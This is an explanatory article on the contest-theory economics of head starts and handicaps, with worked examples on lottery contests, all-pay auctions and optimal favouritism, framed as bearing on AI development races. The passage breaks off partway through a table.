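# Head starts and handicaps in contest design, and what they imply for AI races

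## What do head starts and handicaps change in a contest?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant spends something to win a prize, and nobody gets it back, win or lose. Examples include firms lobbying for the same licence, researchers applying for the same grant and companies racing for the same patent. Economists call what participants spend "effort", whether it is money, hours or laboratory time, and measure it in the same units as the prize. Many contests have a designer, such as an employer or a funding agency, who sets the rules, commits to them and does not compete. The designer can favour a contestant in two basic ways. A head start adds a fixed bonus to a contestant's effort, while a handicap makes one contestant's effort count at a different rate from another's.

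Contest theorists, who use game theory to study such competitions, mostly examine how a designer can use these tools to get more effort from the contestants. They usually recommend helping the weaker side. Two proposals about artificial intelligence would instead widen a gap. One would use export controls to enlarge the United States' lead over China, and the other would give a safety-focused developer a head start over its rivals. Whether a wider gap slows a race depends on the mechanics described below.

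### The tools in real rules

The University of Michigan once scored applicants to its undergraduate college on a 150-point scale, and 100 points secured admission. Black, Hispanic and American Indian applicants automatically received 20 points. A perfect score on the SAT or ACT, the standard American admission tests, earned 12 points, The Washington Times (2003) reported when the Supreme Court struck the system down. The 20 points were a head start because they did not depend on anything the applicant did.

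Public procurement often uses percentages instead. Under a 5 per cent bid preference, for instance, an agency treats a small firm's $1 million offer as if it were $950,000. Losing bidders do not pay their bids, so this is not strictly a contest, but the weighting is the same. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, cite both practices, along with a Canadian research programme that combines the two tools. A head start does not always go to the weaker party, since this programme gives one to researchers with an excellent record and gives more weight to junior scientists' proposals.

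Everyday English draws the line elsewhere. According to Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, the word "handicap" comes from hand in cap, a betting game of 17th-century Britain in which a neutral umpire set the odds. By the middle of the next century people used it for horse races in which an umpire decided how much weight each horse carried. A handicap in that tradition is anything that holds back the stronger side, and a head start is anything that helps the weaker one. The distinction that matters for incentives is arithmetical: a head start adds and a handicap multiplies. (A golf handicap, which subtracts strokes, is a head start in this sense.)

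### Effort, score and the chance of winning

A contestant in the standard model cares about one quantity:

payoff = chance of winning × value of the prize − effort

The winner depends on scores, and effort enters the score through the designer's two tools:

score = weight × effort + head start

Without favouritism, every weight is one and every head start is zero, so each contestant's score equals their effort. A contest success function then turns everyone's scores into chances of winning. Most of the literature uses one of two such functions.

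In a lottery contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total score, so a contestant with 30 of 40 points wins three times in four. In an all-pay auction, the highest score always wins. Both belong to a family named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which the rule raises efforts to some power before comparing them. A power of one gives the lottery contest, and as the power grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction. Chowdhury and colleagues compare the power to the length of a tennis match, since a best-of-five format leaves less to chance than a best-of-three. Franke and colleagues call the choice of which rule better describes a given competition an empirical question.

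### A favourite at 100 and an underdog at 50

Suppose two contestants compete for one prize, which the favourite values at 100 and the underdog at 50. Both know these values, and neither has a head start or handicap yet.

Take the lottery contest first. One more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by roughly the rival's effort divided by the square of total effort. Each contestant keeps adding effort until the next unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize. With F and U for the two efforts, that gives

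100 × U / (F + U)² = 1 for the favourite, and 50 × F / (F + U)² = 1 for the underdog.

Both conditions can hold only if F is twice U. Substituting 2U for F gives an effort of 11.1 for the underdog and 22.2 for the favourite, or 33.3 in total. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* gives the general formula for the total, which is the product of the two values divided by their sum, here 5,000/150.

The all-pay auction has no such pair of fixed efforts, because if either contestant's effort is predictable, the other can respond in a way that makes it a mistake. Suppose the underdog settles on 20. The favourite can then win for certain by bidding slightly more, which wastes the underdog's effort, so the underdog should either outbid the favourite or bid nothing. If the two keep outbidding each other, they reach 50, where the underdog gives up because the prize is worth no more to it. But once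 the underdog bids nothing, the favourite has no reason to bid 50 and drops to almost nothing, so the underdog can profitably come back in.

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) sets out the only equilibrium for two contestants when the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. The favourite picks an effort at random between 0 and 50, with every level equally likely. The underdog stays out half the time and otherwise picks its effort the same way. Neither can do better by choosing differently. If the underdog spends 30, it wins with probability 30/50, which is worth 30 to it, so it breaks even, as it would at any other level up to 50. If the favourite spends 30, it wins with probability 0.8 (the half of the time when the underdog stays out, plus 30/50 of the other half), for a payoff of 80 − 30 = 50. Its payoff is the same at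 every level above zero and up to 50.

| No favouritism, prize values 100 and 50 | Lottery contest | All-pay auction (averages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite's effort | 22.2 | 25 |
| Underdog's effort | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Total effort | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Higher of the two efforts | 22.2 | 29.2 |
| Favourite's chance of winning | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Favourite's payoff | 44.4 | 50 |
| Underdog's payoff | 5.6 | 0 |

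### The discouragement effect

Two equal contestants who both value the prize at 100 would each spend 25 in the lottery contest and an average of 50 in the all-pay auction. If the underdog replaces one of them, total effort drops from 50 to 33.3 in the lottery contest and from 100 to 37.5 in the all-pay auction. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The underdog has little chance of winning and cuts its effort, so the favourite can cut its effort too. The drop is much larger in the all-pay auction because the underdog can't win by luck.

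This is the main theoretical argument for levelling the playing field, meaning using head starts or handicaps to bring the chances of winning closer together, but it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, point out that when contestants value the prize differently, the result depends on which contests are compared. Changing the values from 100 and 100 to 100 and 50 makes the contestants unequal, but it also makes the prize worth less to one of them, which alone would reduce effort. If both values start at 50 and one rises to 100, the lottery contest becomes more unequal, yet total effort rises from 25 to 33.3. If the sum of the values is instead held at 150, an equal pair (75 each) exerts 37.5, so inequality reduces effort by about 4 units. Two equal contestants with values of 66.7 would exert 33.3, the same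 as the unequal pair. Total effort in a two-person lottery contest is always half the harmonic mean of the two values, an average that leans towards the smaller one.

The discouragement effect has stronger support in the all-pay auction. In *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, Yoon (2017) separates the effects of the sum and the ratio of the two contestants' values, and finds that total effort equals half the sum times the ratio of the lower value to the higher. If the sum is fixed at 150, moving from equal values to a ratio of one half therefore halves total effort, from 75 to 37.5. If both values start at 50, raising one to 100 also lowers total effort, from 50 to 37.5. In this second case, the whole reduction comes from the underdog. The favourite's average effort stays at 25 because it depends only on how much the underdog is willing to spend, so the case does not fit the account in which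 both sides slacken.

The textbook story does fit a lottery contest in which both contestants value the prize equally but one is more effective. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* explains that the stronger contestant cuts its effort because it can now get the same chance of winning with less, while the weaker one does so because its effort has become less useful. With a prize of 100 and one contestant twice as effective, each spends 22.2 instead of the 25 they would spend if equally effective. This lottery contest is the only model in common use, up to a relabelling, that Drugov and Ryvkin found to follow the textbook story exactly.

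### What each tool does to the price of a point

Differences in effectiveness, cost and prize value are more alike than they look. Baye and colleagues show this with a change of units. Suppose both contestants value the prize at 100, but each point of score costs the favourite 1 and the underdog 2. Halving the underdog's whole payoff changes none of its decisions, and the result is the payoff of a contestant who values the prize at 50 and has a cost of 1 per point. The underdog in the example could therefore be someone who values the prize less or someone who has higher costs.

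The higher-cost underdog still collects 11.1 points in the lottery contest, but it spends 22.2 to get them. Each unit it spends earns half as many points as a unit spent by the favourite, which is the same effect as a handicap of one half. A tax on a competitor's inputs can therefore work as a handicap even when no one is scoring the contest. The total also depends on whether an observer counts points or spending, since the two contestants together produce 33.3 points and spend 44.4.

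Franke and colleagues make the general point by writing the payoff in terms of scores instead of efforts:

payoff = chance of winning × value of the prize − (score − head start) / weight

A handicap changes the price of every point a contestant has to buy: at a weight of one half, each costs 2. A head start hands over the first few points free and leaves the price of the next one where it was. In the lottery contest, a contestant who is still spending something therefore has no reason to aim for a different score after it receives a head start. Give the underdog 5 free points and it still wants 11.1, so it spends 6.1 and pockets the difference, while the favourite carries on at 22.2. (In the all-pay auction a head start can work quite differently, because a rival has to clear it to win at all.)

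Free points also let a contestant in a lottery contest win without making any effort. Many theorists have ruled this out by assumption, and Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, identifies which assumptions rule it out. One is that the chances of winning should not change when everybody's effort grows by the same factor. Suppose three contestants each have one free point and spend 2, 1 and 0. The first has 3 of the 6 points and wins half the time. If all the efforts double, it has 5 of 9 points and wins more often, because the free points are now a smaller share of the total. A success function with free points therefore violates the assumption. Another is that a contestant who makes no effort should be no different from one who is absent.

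Yu replaces the scaling assumption with a weaker one. When all efforts are multiplied by the same factor, the contestants' chances of winning may change, but the ratio between how much each contestant's effort reduces the other's chance must stay the same. Together with two standard assumptions, this implies that each contestant's score is a head start plus a weighted power of effort. Yu notes that critics have called head starts ad hoc in contests with luck, and this result gives them a formal basis. The scaling example also shows that a fixed bonus matters less as efforts grow, whereas the effect of a handicap does not shrink.

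### What the designer wants

The best rule depends on what the designer wants, and Chowdhury and colleagues list several possible objectives. A sports organiser may want the highest total effort. The sponsor of a research competition may care only about the highest single effort, since it will use just the winning design. A recruiter wants the best candidate to win, so would not want a rule that evened out the chances. Where effort produces nothing of value, as in much lobbying, the aim is to minimise it. Mealem and Nitzan observe that researchers studying rent-seeking (spending to capture a benefit instead of creating one) treat effort as a loss to society, while a corrupt official who collects the effort as bribes would like as much as possible.

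In the example, the all-pay auction does better than the lottery contest on the first three counts and worse on the last, with 37.5 units spent against the lottery's 33.3. But the lottery contest produces more total effort once the favourite's value exceeds about 2.4 times the underdog's, because a little luck keeps a much weaker underdog trying.

Most of the theory nevertheless assumes a designer who wants to maximise total effort. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption and defend it for cases such as students' study time, but they call it highly questionable where effort means corruption or wasted resources.

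## Does levelling the playing field always raise effort?

With two contestants, a handicap that evens out their chances raises total effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. But this result depends on there being only two contestants, and on a designer who knows how strong each one is and wants only the highest total effort. Without those conditions, the best design may only partly even out the chances, use no handicap, or even favour the stronger side.

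### Two contestants in a lottery contest

Take the favourite who values the prize at 100 and the underdog who values it at 50, and let each unit of the underdog's effort count w times. (Only the ratio of the weights matters, so scaling down the favourite's effort would do the same job.) The favourite now wins with probability F / (F + wU). One more unit of effort raises that chance by wU / (F + wU)², and the favourite stops adding effort when

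100 × wU / (F + wU)² = 1.

Multiply both sides by F. The right side becomes the favourite's effort, and the left side becomes 100 times the favourite's chance of winning times the underdog's chance. The same steps work for the underdog, so for each contestant

effort = value of the prize × own chance of winning × rival's chance of winning.

The weight has dropped out, so it affects effort only by changing the chances of winning. The product of the two chances is the same for both contestants, so the favourite puts in twice as much effort as the underdog whatever the weight, and total effort is 150 times that product.

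Without a handicap, the favourite's chance of winning is 2/3 and the underdog's is 1/3. Their product is 2/9, so total effort is 150 × 2/9 = 33.3, as before. The product is largest when both chances are 1/2, so the most total effort the designer can get is 150 × 1/4 = 37.5. A weight of 2 on the underdog's effort achieves this because the favourite exerts twice as much effort. The underdog's effort rises from 11.1 to 12.5 and the favourite's from 22.2 to 25. The favourite's payoff falls from 44.4 to 25, while the underdog's rises from 5.6 to 12.5.

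The total of 37.5 is the same as for two contestants who each have a value of 75, so the handicap restores all the effort lost to inequality when the sum of the values is fixed.

*On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) shows that equal chances remain best for two contestants under much broader conditions, including when effort has diminishing returns and each extra unit is harder to supply than the last. Each contestant's effort still increases with the product of its chance of winning and its chance of losing. This product is the same for both contestants, so both efforts peak when their chances are equal.

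### Two contestants in an all-pay auction

The same weight of 2 has a much larger effect when the highest score always wins. The underdog now needs only half a unit of effort per point, so it is willing to go up to 100 points for a prize worth 50. The favourite is also willing to go up to 100 points. Because they are evenly matched in points, each picks a score at random between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. The favourite exerts 50 units of effort on average and the underdog 25, for a total of 75.

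*Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, by Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, gives the general rule that the best weight equals the ratio of the two values. Total effort then equals the average of the values, here (100 + 50)/2 = 75, and each contestant's expected payoff is zero.

Levelling doubles effort here, whereas it raises effort by only one eighth in the lottery contest. The handicap brings in an underdog that would otherwise stay out half the time, and it stops the favourite from guaranteeing a win by spending 50.

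The two contests also differ in how much a mistake costs:

| Weight on the underdog's effort | Total effort, lottery contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no handicap) | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 1.5 | 36.7 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 36 | 50 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

The optimal handicap assumes that the designer knows both values, and errors reduce total effort far more in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. In the lottery contest, a weight of 1.5 captures most of the gain, and a weight of 3 loses little. In the all-pay auction, total effort rises in proportion to the weight until the weight reaches 2, then falls quickly. In both, a designer who thinks the favourite is four times as strong when it is only twice as strong gets the same total effort as with no handicap.

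### A third contestant

Suppose a second underdog joins the lottery contest, so that the values are 100, 50 and 50. Each contestant's effort still equals its value times its chance of winning times its chance of losing, so effort is still highest when the chance of winning is one half. But the three chances must add up to one, so they cannot all be one half. The designer should divide them in the way that produces the most total effort.

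For a contestant with value V and chance p, a small increase in the chance raises effort at the rate V × (1 − 2p). If all three have a one-third chance, this rate is 33.3 for the favourite and 16.7 for each underdog. Equal chances therefore do not maximise total effort, because moving some probability back to the favourite increases it. Total effort is highest when the favourite has a 40 per cent chance and each underdog has 30 per cent, which makes all three rates equal at 20.

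| Values 100, 50 and 50 | No handicap | Best weights | Equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on each underdog's effort | 1 | 1.71 | 2 |
| Favourite's chance of winning | 60% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Each underdog's chance | 20% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Favourite's effort | 24 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Each underdog's effort | 8 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| Total effort | 40 | 45 | 44.4 |

The best weights raise total effort from 40 to 45 by shifting 20 percentage points of the chance of winning from the favourite to the underdogs. The favourite works exactly as hard with a 40 per cent chance as with a 60 per cent chance, because effort depends on the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing, and 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. Fu and Wu use this argument to prove that, with three or more contestants, nobody should have a chance of one half or more. In this example, giving everyone an equal chance would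 produce only 0.6 units less effort than the best weights, and still much more than no handicap.

Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013), in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants*, solved the problem for any number of contestants. In the form that Franke and colleagues later gave it, the highest total effort is

¼ × [sum of the values − (k − 2)² / sum of (1/value)],

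where k is the number of contestants who make any effort and the sums run over those contestants. For values of 100, 50 and 50, the sum of the values is 200 and the sum of the reciprocals is 0.05, so the total is ¼ × (200 − 20) = 45. With two contestants the second term vanishes, leaving a quarter of the sum of the values, which is the 37.5 found above.

The best weights are proportional to

1 / [value + (k − 2) / sum of (1/value)].

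With two contestants, the weights are the inverse of the values, which fully cancels the difference in values. With more than two, the formula adds the same constant to every value before inverting it. In the example the constant is 20, so the favourite's weight is proportional to 1/120 and each underdog's to 1/70, and each underdog's effort counts 1.71 times as much as the favourite's. The constant makes the weights less unequal than the values, so they only partly level the contest.

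### Who stays in the contest

Handicaps also affect who takes part. Suppose the third contestant values the prize at only 30. In a lottery contest without handicaps it would stay out, because the other two already exert a total effort of 33.3, and joining is worthwhile only for a contestant that values the prize at more than that. A designer can still raise total effort by using handicaps to bring it in. If the favourite and the first underdog have equal chances, moving one percentage point from each to the newcomer lowers their combined effort by only 0.015, since effort hardly responds to small changes around a chance of one half. The newcomer, with a 2 per cent chance, contributes 0.59. The best weights for all three yield a total effort of 41.1, against 37.5 from levelling the first two and leaving the newcomer out.

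This reasoning holds however weak the third contestant is, so the effort-maximising lottery contest always has at least three active contestants if three are available, but it may leave others out. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the 2013 paper, gives an example equivalent to seven contestants with values of 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20, 16.7 and 14.3. Without handicaps, only the top two compete, and their total effort is 33.3. The best weights bring in the next two and raise the total to 42.1. They leave out the weakest three because the chance of winning needed to make those three compete produces more effort when it goes to the other contestants.

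This result holds only if luck helps decide the contest. According to the 2009 paper, normally only two contestants are active in an all-pay auction without handicaps, and a third adds nothing.

### How decisive the contest is

The higher the power to which a Tullock contest raises efforts, the more decisive the contest is, meaning that a given advantage in effort wins more reliably. If the designer applies the weight before raising efforts to the power, a weight of 2 equalises the chances of the original two contestants at any power up to 2. Total effort is then 37.5 times the power, so at a power of 2 it reaches 75, the same as in the best all-pay auction.

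The gain from levelling depends strongly on this power. At a power of one half, levelling raises total effort only from 18.2 to 18.75, because the underdog already has reason to try when luck plays a large part. The gain is 12.5 per cent in the lottery contest and 100 per cent in the all-pay auction.

When the rules or the law prevent a designer from treating contestants differently, the designer can still choose how decisive the contest is. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, call this covert discrimination because the same rule applies to everyone but affects strong and weak contestants differently. A possible example is the International Table Tennis Federation's larger ball, which Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, describe as an attempt to limit the dominance of Chinese players.

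Epstein and colleagues prove that, for any two unequal contestants, a designer who cannot use handicaps can find a power below 2 that produces more total effort than the all-pay auction. With values of 100 and 50, a power of about 1.38 yields 41.6, compared with 37.5 in the all-pay auction and 33.3 in the lottery contest. Raising the power makes the contest more decisive, which at first makes effort more worthwhile for both contestants. But at about 1.38 the underdog's expected payoff reaches zero, and above that it would sometimes rather stay out. A handicap removes this obstacle, so the designer can then raise the power to 2.

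*Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (Nti, 2004) also lets the designer choose the form of the contest. When extra effort has diminishing returns, the best rule weights each contestant's effort according to their valuation, discounting the favourite's. With no restriction on the rule, the best contest is equivalent to an all-pay auction with a reserve price, a minimum effort needed to win. A minimum just below 100 would make the favourite exert effort worth almost its full valuation, more than the 75 that levelling can produce, while the underdog would make no effort. Epstein and colleagues exclude such outcomes by considering only rules under which both contestants take part, and compare this restriction to a legal requirement that contests encourage participation. They do not claim that their rules are the best of that kind. Franke and colleagues report that the best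 head start produces more total effort than the best handicap in a two-person all-pay auction.

### When the favourite should get the extra weight

When a contest has three contestants and depends mostly on luck, the designer can raise total effort by helping the favourite instead of handicapping it. Suppose the values are again 100, 50 and 50, but the power is only 0.2. Total effort is still highest when the chances of winning are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, because changing the power scales all three efforts equally. But without any handicap the favourite now wins only about 37 per cent of the time, so the designer should count its effort about 1.8 times as much as an underdog's. This raises total effort only from 8.97 to 9.00. The best policy switches from handicapping the favourite to helping it when the power falls below about 0.35.

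This example applies a general finding by Fu and Wu, who show that the best weights can favour stronger contestants and that a middle-ranked contestant may even receive the most help. They also find that, at the opposite extreme, the strongest contestant can become the least likely to win if extra effort gets much harder very quickly. A favourite already close to its limit hardly responds to a better chance of winning, so the designer gets more effort by giving that chance to a weaker contestant.

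These reversals require at least three contestants. With two, equal chances remain the target, and the weaker contestant gets the help.

### Designers who want something else

A company choosing its next chief executive may care only about how much the winner has developed their skills, because the losing candidates often leave. Fu and Wu cite General Electric and Hewlett-Packard as companies that have had trouble keeping them. Fu and Wu prove that a contest designer who wants to maximise the winner's expected effort should keep only the two strongest contestants active and let the stronger one win more often.

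In the lottery contest with values of 100 and 50, the winner's expected effort is highest when the favourite has about a 58 per cent chance of winning, which requires a weight of 1.46 on the underdog's effort instead of 2. Expected effort is then 19.2, compared with 18.75 at equal chances and 18.5 without a handicap. Partial levelling is still useful, but the differences are small. The choice between maximising total effort and maximising the winner's effort matters more for weaker contestants, since a designer maximising total effort should always bring in a third.

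Other designers want the prize to go to whoever values it most. Fu and Wu allow for this by adding the winner's expected valuation of the prize to total effort. If the two count equally, a two-person lottery contest does best without a handicap. With values of 100 and 50, the contest without a handicap yields 33.3 in effort and 83.3 in the winner's expected valuation, or 116.7 in all. Levelling yields 37.5 and 75, or 112.5 in all. The result holds for any pair of values, because without a handicap each contestant already has the chance of winning that maximizes the sum.

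The same is true of a designer who puts a weight of one third on the contestants' payoffs and two thirds on their effort. If the weight on payoffs is above one half, more effort makes the designer worse off. Epstein and colleagues, citing their own 2011 work, report that with enough weight on the contestants' welfare, the designer does best to hold no real contest and give the prize to the contestant who values it more.

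A sports organiser may have the opposite preference, because spectators enjoy suspense as well as effort. In the three-person example, such an organiser would push the favourite's chance of winning below 40 per cent, towards one third.

### Treating identical contestants differently

If levelling always raised effort, a designer who wants the most effort from two identical contestants should treat them identically. This is correct in the lottery contest with multiplicative weights when everyone knows that the contestants are identical. In *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2016) argue that this result depends more on the particular models in use than on any general principle. They show that, in a wide class of contests, a very small bias between identical contestants has almost no effect on total effort. Equal treatment is therefore a stationary point, but it may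 be either a local maximum or a local minimum of total effort.

Which of them is right depends partly on how the cost of effort rises. Drugov and Ryvkin consider a contest in which the winner is whoever has the higher sum of effort and luck, and every level of relative luck within some range is equally likely. The designer increases the weight on one contestant's effort and reduces the weight on the other's by the same percentage. This raises the reward for an extra unit of effort for one and lowers it for the other by equal amounts. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, but the increases get smaller, the favoured contestant adds more effort than the other cuts. In their example, a 20 per cent change in the weights raises one contestant's effort by 44 per cent and lowers the other's by 36 per cent, so total effort rises by 4 per cent (provided there is enough luck that neither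 is certain to win). If the increases get larger, the bias reduces total effort.

The effect of levelling on effort also depends on the pattern of luck. Extra effort is most likely to change who wins when the contest is likely to be close. Suppose one judge strongly prefers one of two styles, and nobody knows which. Two otherwise identical contestants using different styles will rarely finish close together, because the judge's taste will put one of them well ahead. A fixed bonus for one of them can make a close finish more likely, and then both work harder. In this model, that finding does not depend on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as contestants work harder.

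Bias can also raise effort when the designer knows that one contestant is much stronger but not which one. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 100 and the other at 10, and both know which is which. A lottery contest without handicaps produces a total effort of 9.1. If the designer tosses a coin to decide whose effort to multiply by ten, half the time the weaker contestant is favoured, which levels the contest and raises total effort to 27.5. The other half of the time the stronger one is favoured, and total effort falls to 1.1. The average is 14.3, which is above 9.1 because effort was already so low that favouring the wrong contestant could not reduce it by much.

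The same gamble fails for values of 100 and 50, where counting a randomly chosen contestant's effort twice gives an average of 30.8, compared with 33.3 without a handicap. Drugov and Ryvkin put the dividing line at a strength ratio of 2 + √3, or about 3.7. Below that ratio, a designer who cannot tell the favourite from the underdog should use no handicap.

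## Who should get a head start when the highest effort wins?

In an all-pay auction between two contestants, a head start for the underdog can raise total effort more than any handicap. If the contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, a head start of 50 raises total effort from 37.5 to 87.5, compared with 75 under the best handicap. But a head start of 100 reduces it to zero. With more than two contestants, a head start may raise total effort most when it goes to the weakest. If each contestant's value for the prize is private, it may be best to give no head start.

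### A bonus that the favourite has to clear

In a lottery contest, the underdog uses free points to replace its own effort, and the favourite's effort stays the same. In an all-pay auction, the favourite has to respond. Suppose the underdog receives 20 free points. A favourite that spends less than 20 now loses for certain, so it must either stay out or spend more than 20. Competing is better, because the underdog never spends more than 50 and so never scores above 70. By spending slightly more than 70, the favourite wins for certain and keeps almost 30.

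*Contests with endogenous discrimination* (Li and Yu, 2012) finds the best head start for this two-person case. As in the contest without a head start, each contestant picks its effort at random, with probabilities such that the other can't gain by changing its strategy.

Each unit of effort costs the underdog 1, which is 2 per cent of the prize of 50. The underdog is willing to spend any amount between 0 and 50 only if each extra unit raises its chance of winning by exactly 2 percentage points. This requires the favourite to spread its bids evenly over a range of 50 units, starting at the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 20, the favourite bids between 20 and 70, and its average effort rises from 25 to 45.

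The underdog's pattern must likewise make the favourite indifferent. A unit of effort costs the favourite 1 and the prize is worth 100, so each extra unit must raise its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, whatever the bonus. The underdog therefore does what it did without a head start, staying out half the time, and its average effort remains 12.5.

Total effort therefore rises by one unit for each unit of bonus, until the bonus reaches 50. The favourite then bids between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, and the total is 87.5. Franke and colleagues give Li and Yu's general formula for the best total, with V for the favourite's value and U for the underdog's:

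total effort = V − U/2 + U²/(2V), here 100 − 25 + 12.5.

The higher of the two efforts rises from 29.2 to 75.

A bonus of 50 equalises the highest score that each contestant is willing to reach, at 100, but it does not change their chances of winning. The favourite still wins three times in four, because its bids rise by as much as the underdog's score does. Mealem and Nitzan describe the change as a transfer to the designer of everything the favourite would have gained. The favourite's expected payoff falls from 50 without the bonus to zero with it.

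The head start also produces more total effort than the handicap because it leaves the odds unchanged. The best version of either tool leaves both contestants with an expected payoff of zero, so total effort equals the prize's average value to the winner. With the best handicap, each contestant wins half the time, so the average is 75. With the best head start, the favourite wins three-quarters of the time, which raises the average to ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 50 = 87.5.

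### When the bonus exceeds the gap

If the bonus rises to 75, the underdog can score 100 by spending 25, and the favourite will not spend more than 100 on a prize worth 100. The underdog can therefore guarantee a win and a profit of 25, while the favourite can no longer expect any profit. All the serious competition takes place within the 25 units between scores of 75 and 100.

The rules for keeping each other indifferent still apply, but over this shorter range:

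- The favourite's bids must add 2 percentage points per unit over 25 units, so it bids only half the time. When it bids it spends 87.5 on average, which makes 43.75 overall.
- The underdog's effort must add 1 percentage point per unit over 25 units, so it spends something only a quarter of the time. It then spends 12.5 on average, which makes 3.1 overall.

Together they spend 46.9. At a bonus of 100 the range has shrunk to nothing: the favourite would have to spend its whole prize just to draw level, so it stays out, and the underdog wins without spending anything. For any bonus b between 50 and 100, the same steps give

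total effort = 150 − b − b²/200.

| Underdog's bonus | Favourite's average effort | Underdog's average effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 64 | 8 | 72 | 64% | 0 | 10 |
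| 75 | 43.8 | 3.1 | 46.9 | 44% | 0 | 25 |
| 90 | 19 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 19% | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

Total effort falls faster above the best bonus than it rises below it, so a bonus set 10 too high loses 15.5 units of effort, while one set 10 too low loses 10. Any bonus above about 80 is worse than none. A designer who wanted equal chances of winning would choose a bonus of about 71 and get a total effort of only 54, so in this contest even odds are a poor guide to the best head start.

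*Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) gives a quick way to find the turning point without calculating any bids. A contestant's reach is the highest score it could achieve without putting in more effort than the prize is worth to it. In a contest for one prize, the contestant with the highest reach has an expected gain equal to its prize value minus the effort it needs to match the second-highest reach. The others have an expected gain of zero. With a bonus of 20, the favourite's reach is 100 and the underdog's is 70, so the favourite's expected gain is 30. With a bonus of 75, the reaches are 100 and 125, and the underdog needs 25 units of effort to score 100, so its expected gain is 25. Effort is highest when the reaches are equal, because then both contestants have an expected gain of zero.

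Competition stops when a contestant's head start is as large as the value the rival places on the prize. In this contest, a head start of only 50 for the favourite would be enough.

In a lottery contest, luck also plays a part, so the highest effort doesn't always win. Franke and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, with two contestants, a bonus for the underdog raises total effort only if the favourite values the prize more than three times as much as the underdog does. With values of 100 and 50, no bonus raises total effort above the 33.3 that the two spend without one. When the condition is met, the designer should set the bonus at a quarter of the favourite's value. The underdog then makes no effort, and the favourite spends an amount equal to the bonus. With values of 100 and 20, this raises total effort from 16.7 to 25.

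### Incumbents and the prize they defend

Many head starts come from past events rather than from a designer's choice. A worker may have longer tenure than a rival for promotion, or a firm may start a research race with better technology. In *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, Konrad (2002) asked how such an advantage affects an incumbent who can increase the prize before a rival arrives.

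In his model both sides value the prize equally. If it is worth 100 and the incumbent has a head start of 20, the two together spend 80 on average. The incumbent's expected payoff is 20 and the rival's is zero. If the prize is worth only 20, the rival stays out, nobody spends anything, and the incumbent gets the full 20. The larger prize therefore leaves the incumbent no better off on average, because competing for it uses up the extra 80.

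This gives the incumbent a reason to keep the prize small. Suppose an investment of k creates a prize worth 20 times the square root of k, and the head start is 100. An incumbent with no rival would invest 100 and create a prize of 200. An incumbent who expects a challenge invests only 25, which creates a prize of 100, the largest that will not attract the rival. If investment becomes more productive, so that the prize is 25 times the square root of k, the incumbent invests only 16, which now creates the same prize of 100. Konrad shows more generally that higher productivity reduces investment whenever the incumbent is keeping the prize just small enough to deter the rival.

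An incumbent with a proportional advantage, by contrast, keeps part of every addition to the prize even when the rival competes. If it needs only 0.8 units of effort to match each unit of the rival's, it keeps a fifth. It may therefore invest beyond the threshold, even though doing so leads to a contest. Two incumbents with the same chance of staying in office can thus have quite different reasons to invest, depending on which kind of advantage they have.

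Konrad applied the model to dictators, who can spend oil revenue on infrastructure or take it for themselves. He contrasted Saudi Arabia, whose long-established monarchy had invested heavily, with Nigeria, which had had 11 leaders since 1960 and had built little infrastructure with its oil revenue. He presented the comparison as suggestive rather than as a systematic test. It illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

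The order of moves also matters. If the rival has to commit its effort first, an incumbent with both kinds of advantage can top any bid worth making, so the rival does not try and neither side spends anything. If the incumbent moves first, it spends just enough to keep the rival out. Konrad also checked a lottery version, in which luck plays a part and both sides value the prize equally. A head start worth a quarter of the prize is enough for its holder to stop spending, and one worth the whole prize stops the rival as well, so an excessive head start ends the contest in both versions.

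### Choosing an opponent for the favourite

When several contestants are weaker than the favourite, the designer must decide which to help. Suppose the contestants value the prize at 100, 50 and 30. Helping the second contestant with a bonus of 50 yields 87.5, as before. Helping the weakest with a bonus of 70 yields 89.5. The second contestant then stays out, since it would have to bid more than 70 for a prize worth 50.

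A weaker opponent allows a larger bonus, and the favourite has to clear it. But a weaker opponent also contributes less effort of its own. The earlier accounting shows how the two effects balance. Neither active contestant keeps anything, so total effort falls short of 100 only because the prize sometimes goes to someone who values it less. The shortfall is the opponent's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in values:

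| Opponent's value (favourite's value is 100) | Best bonus | Opponent's chance of winning | Shortfall | Total effort |
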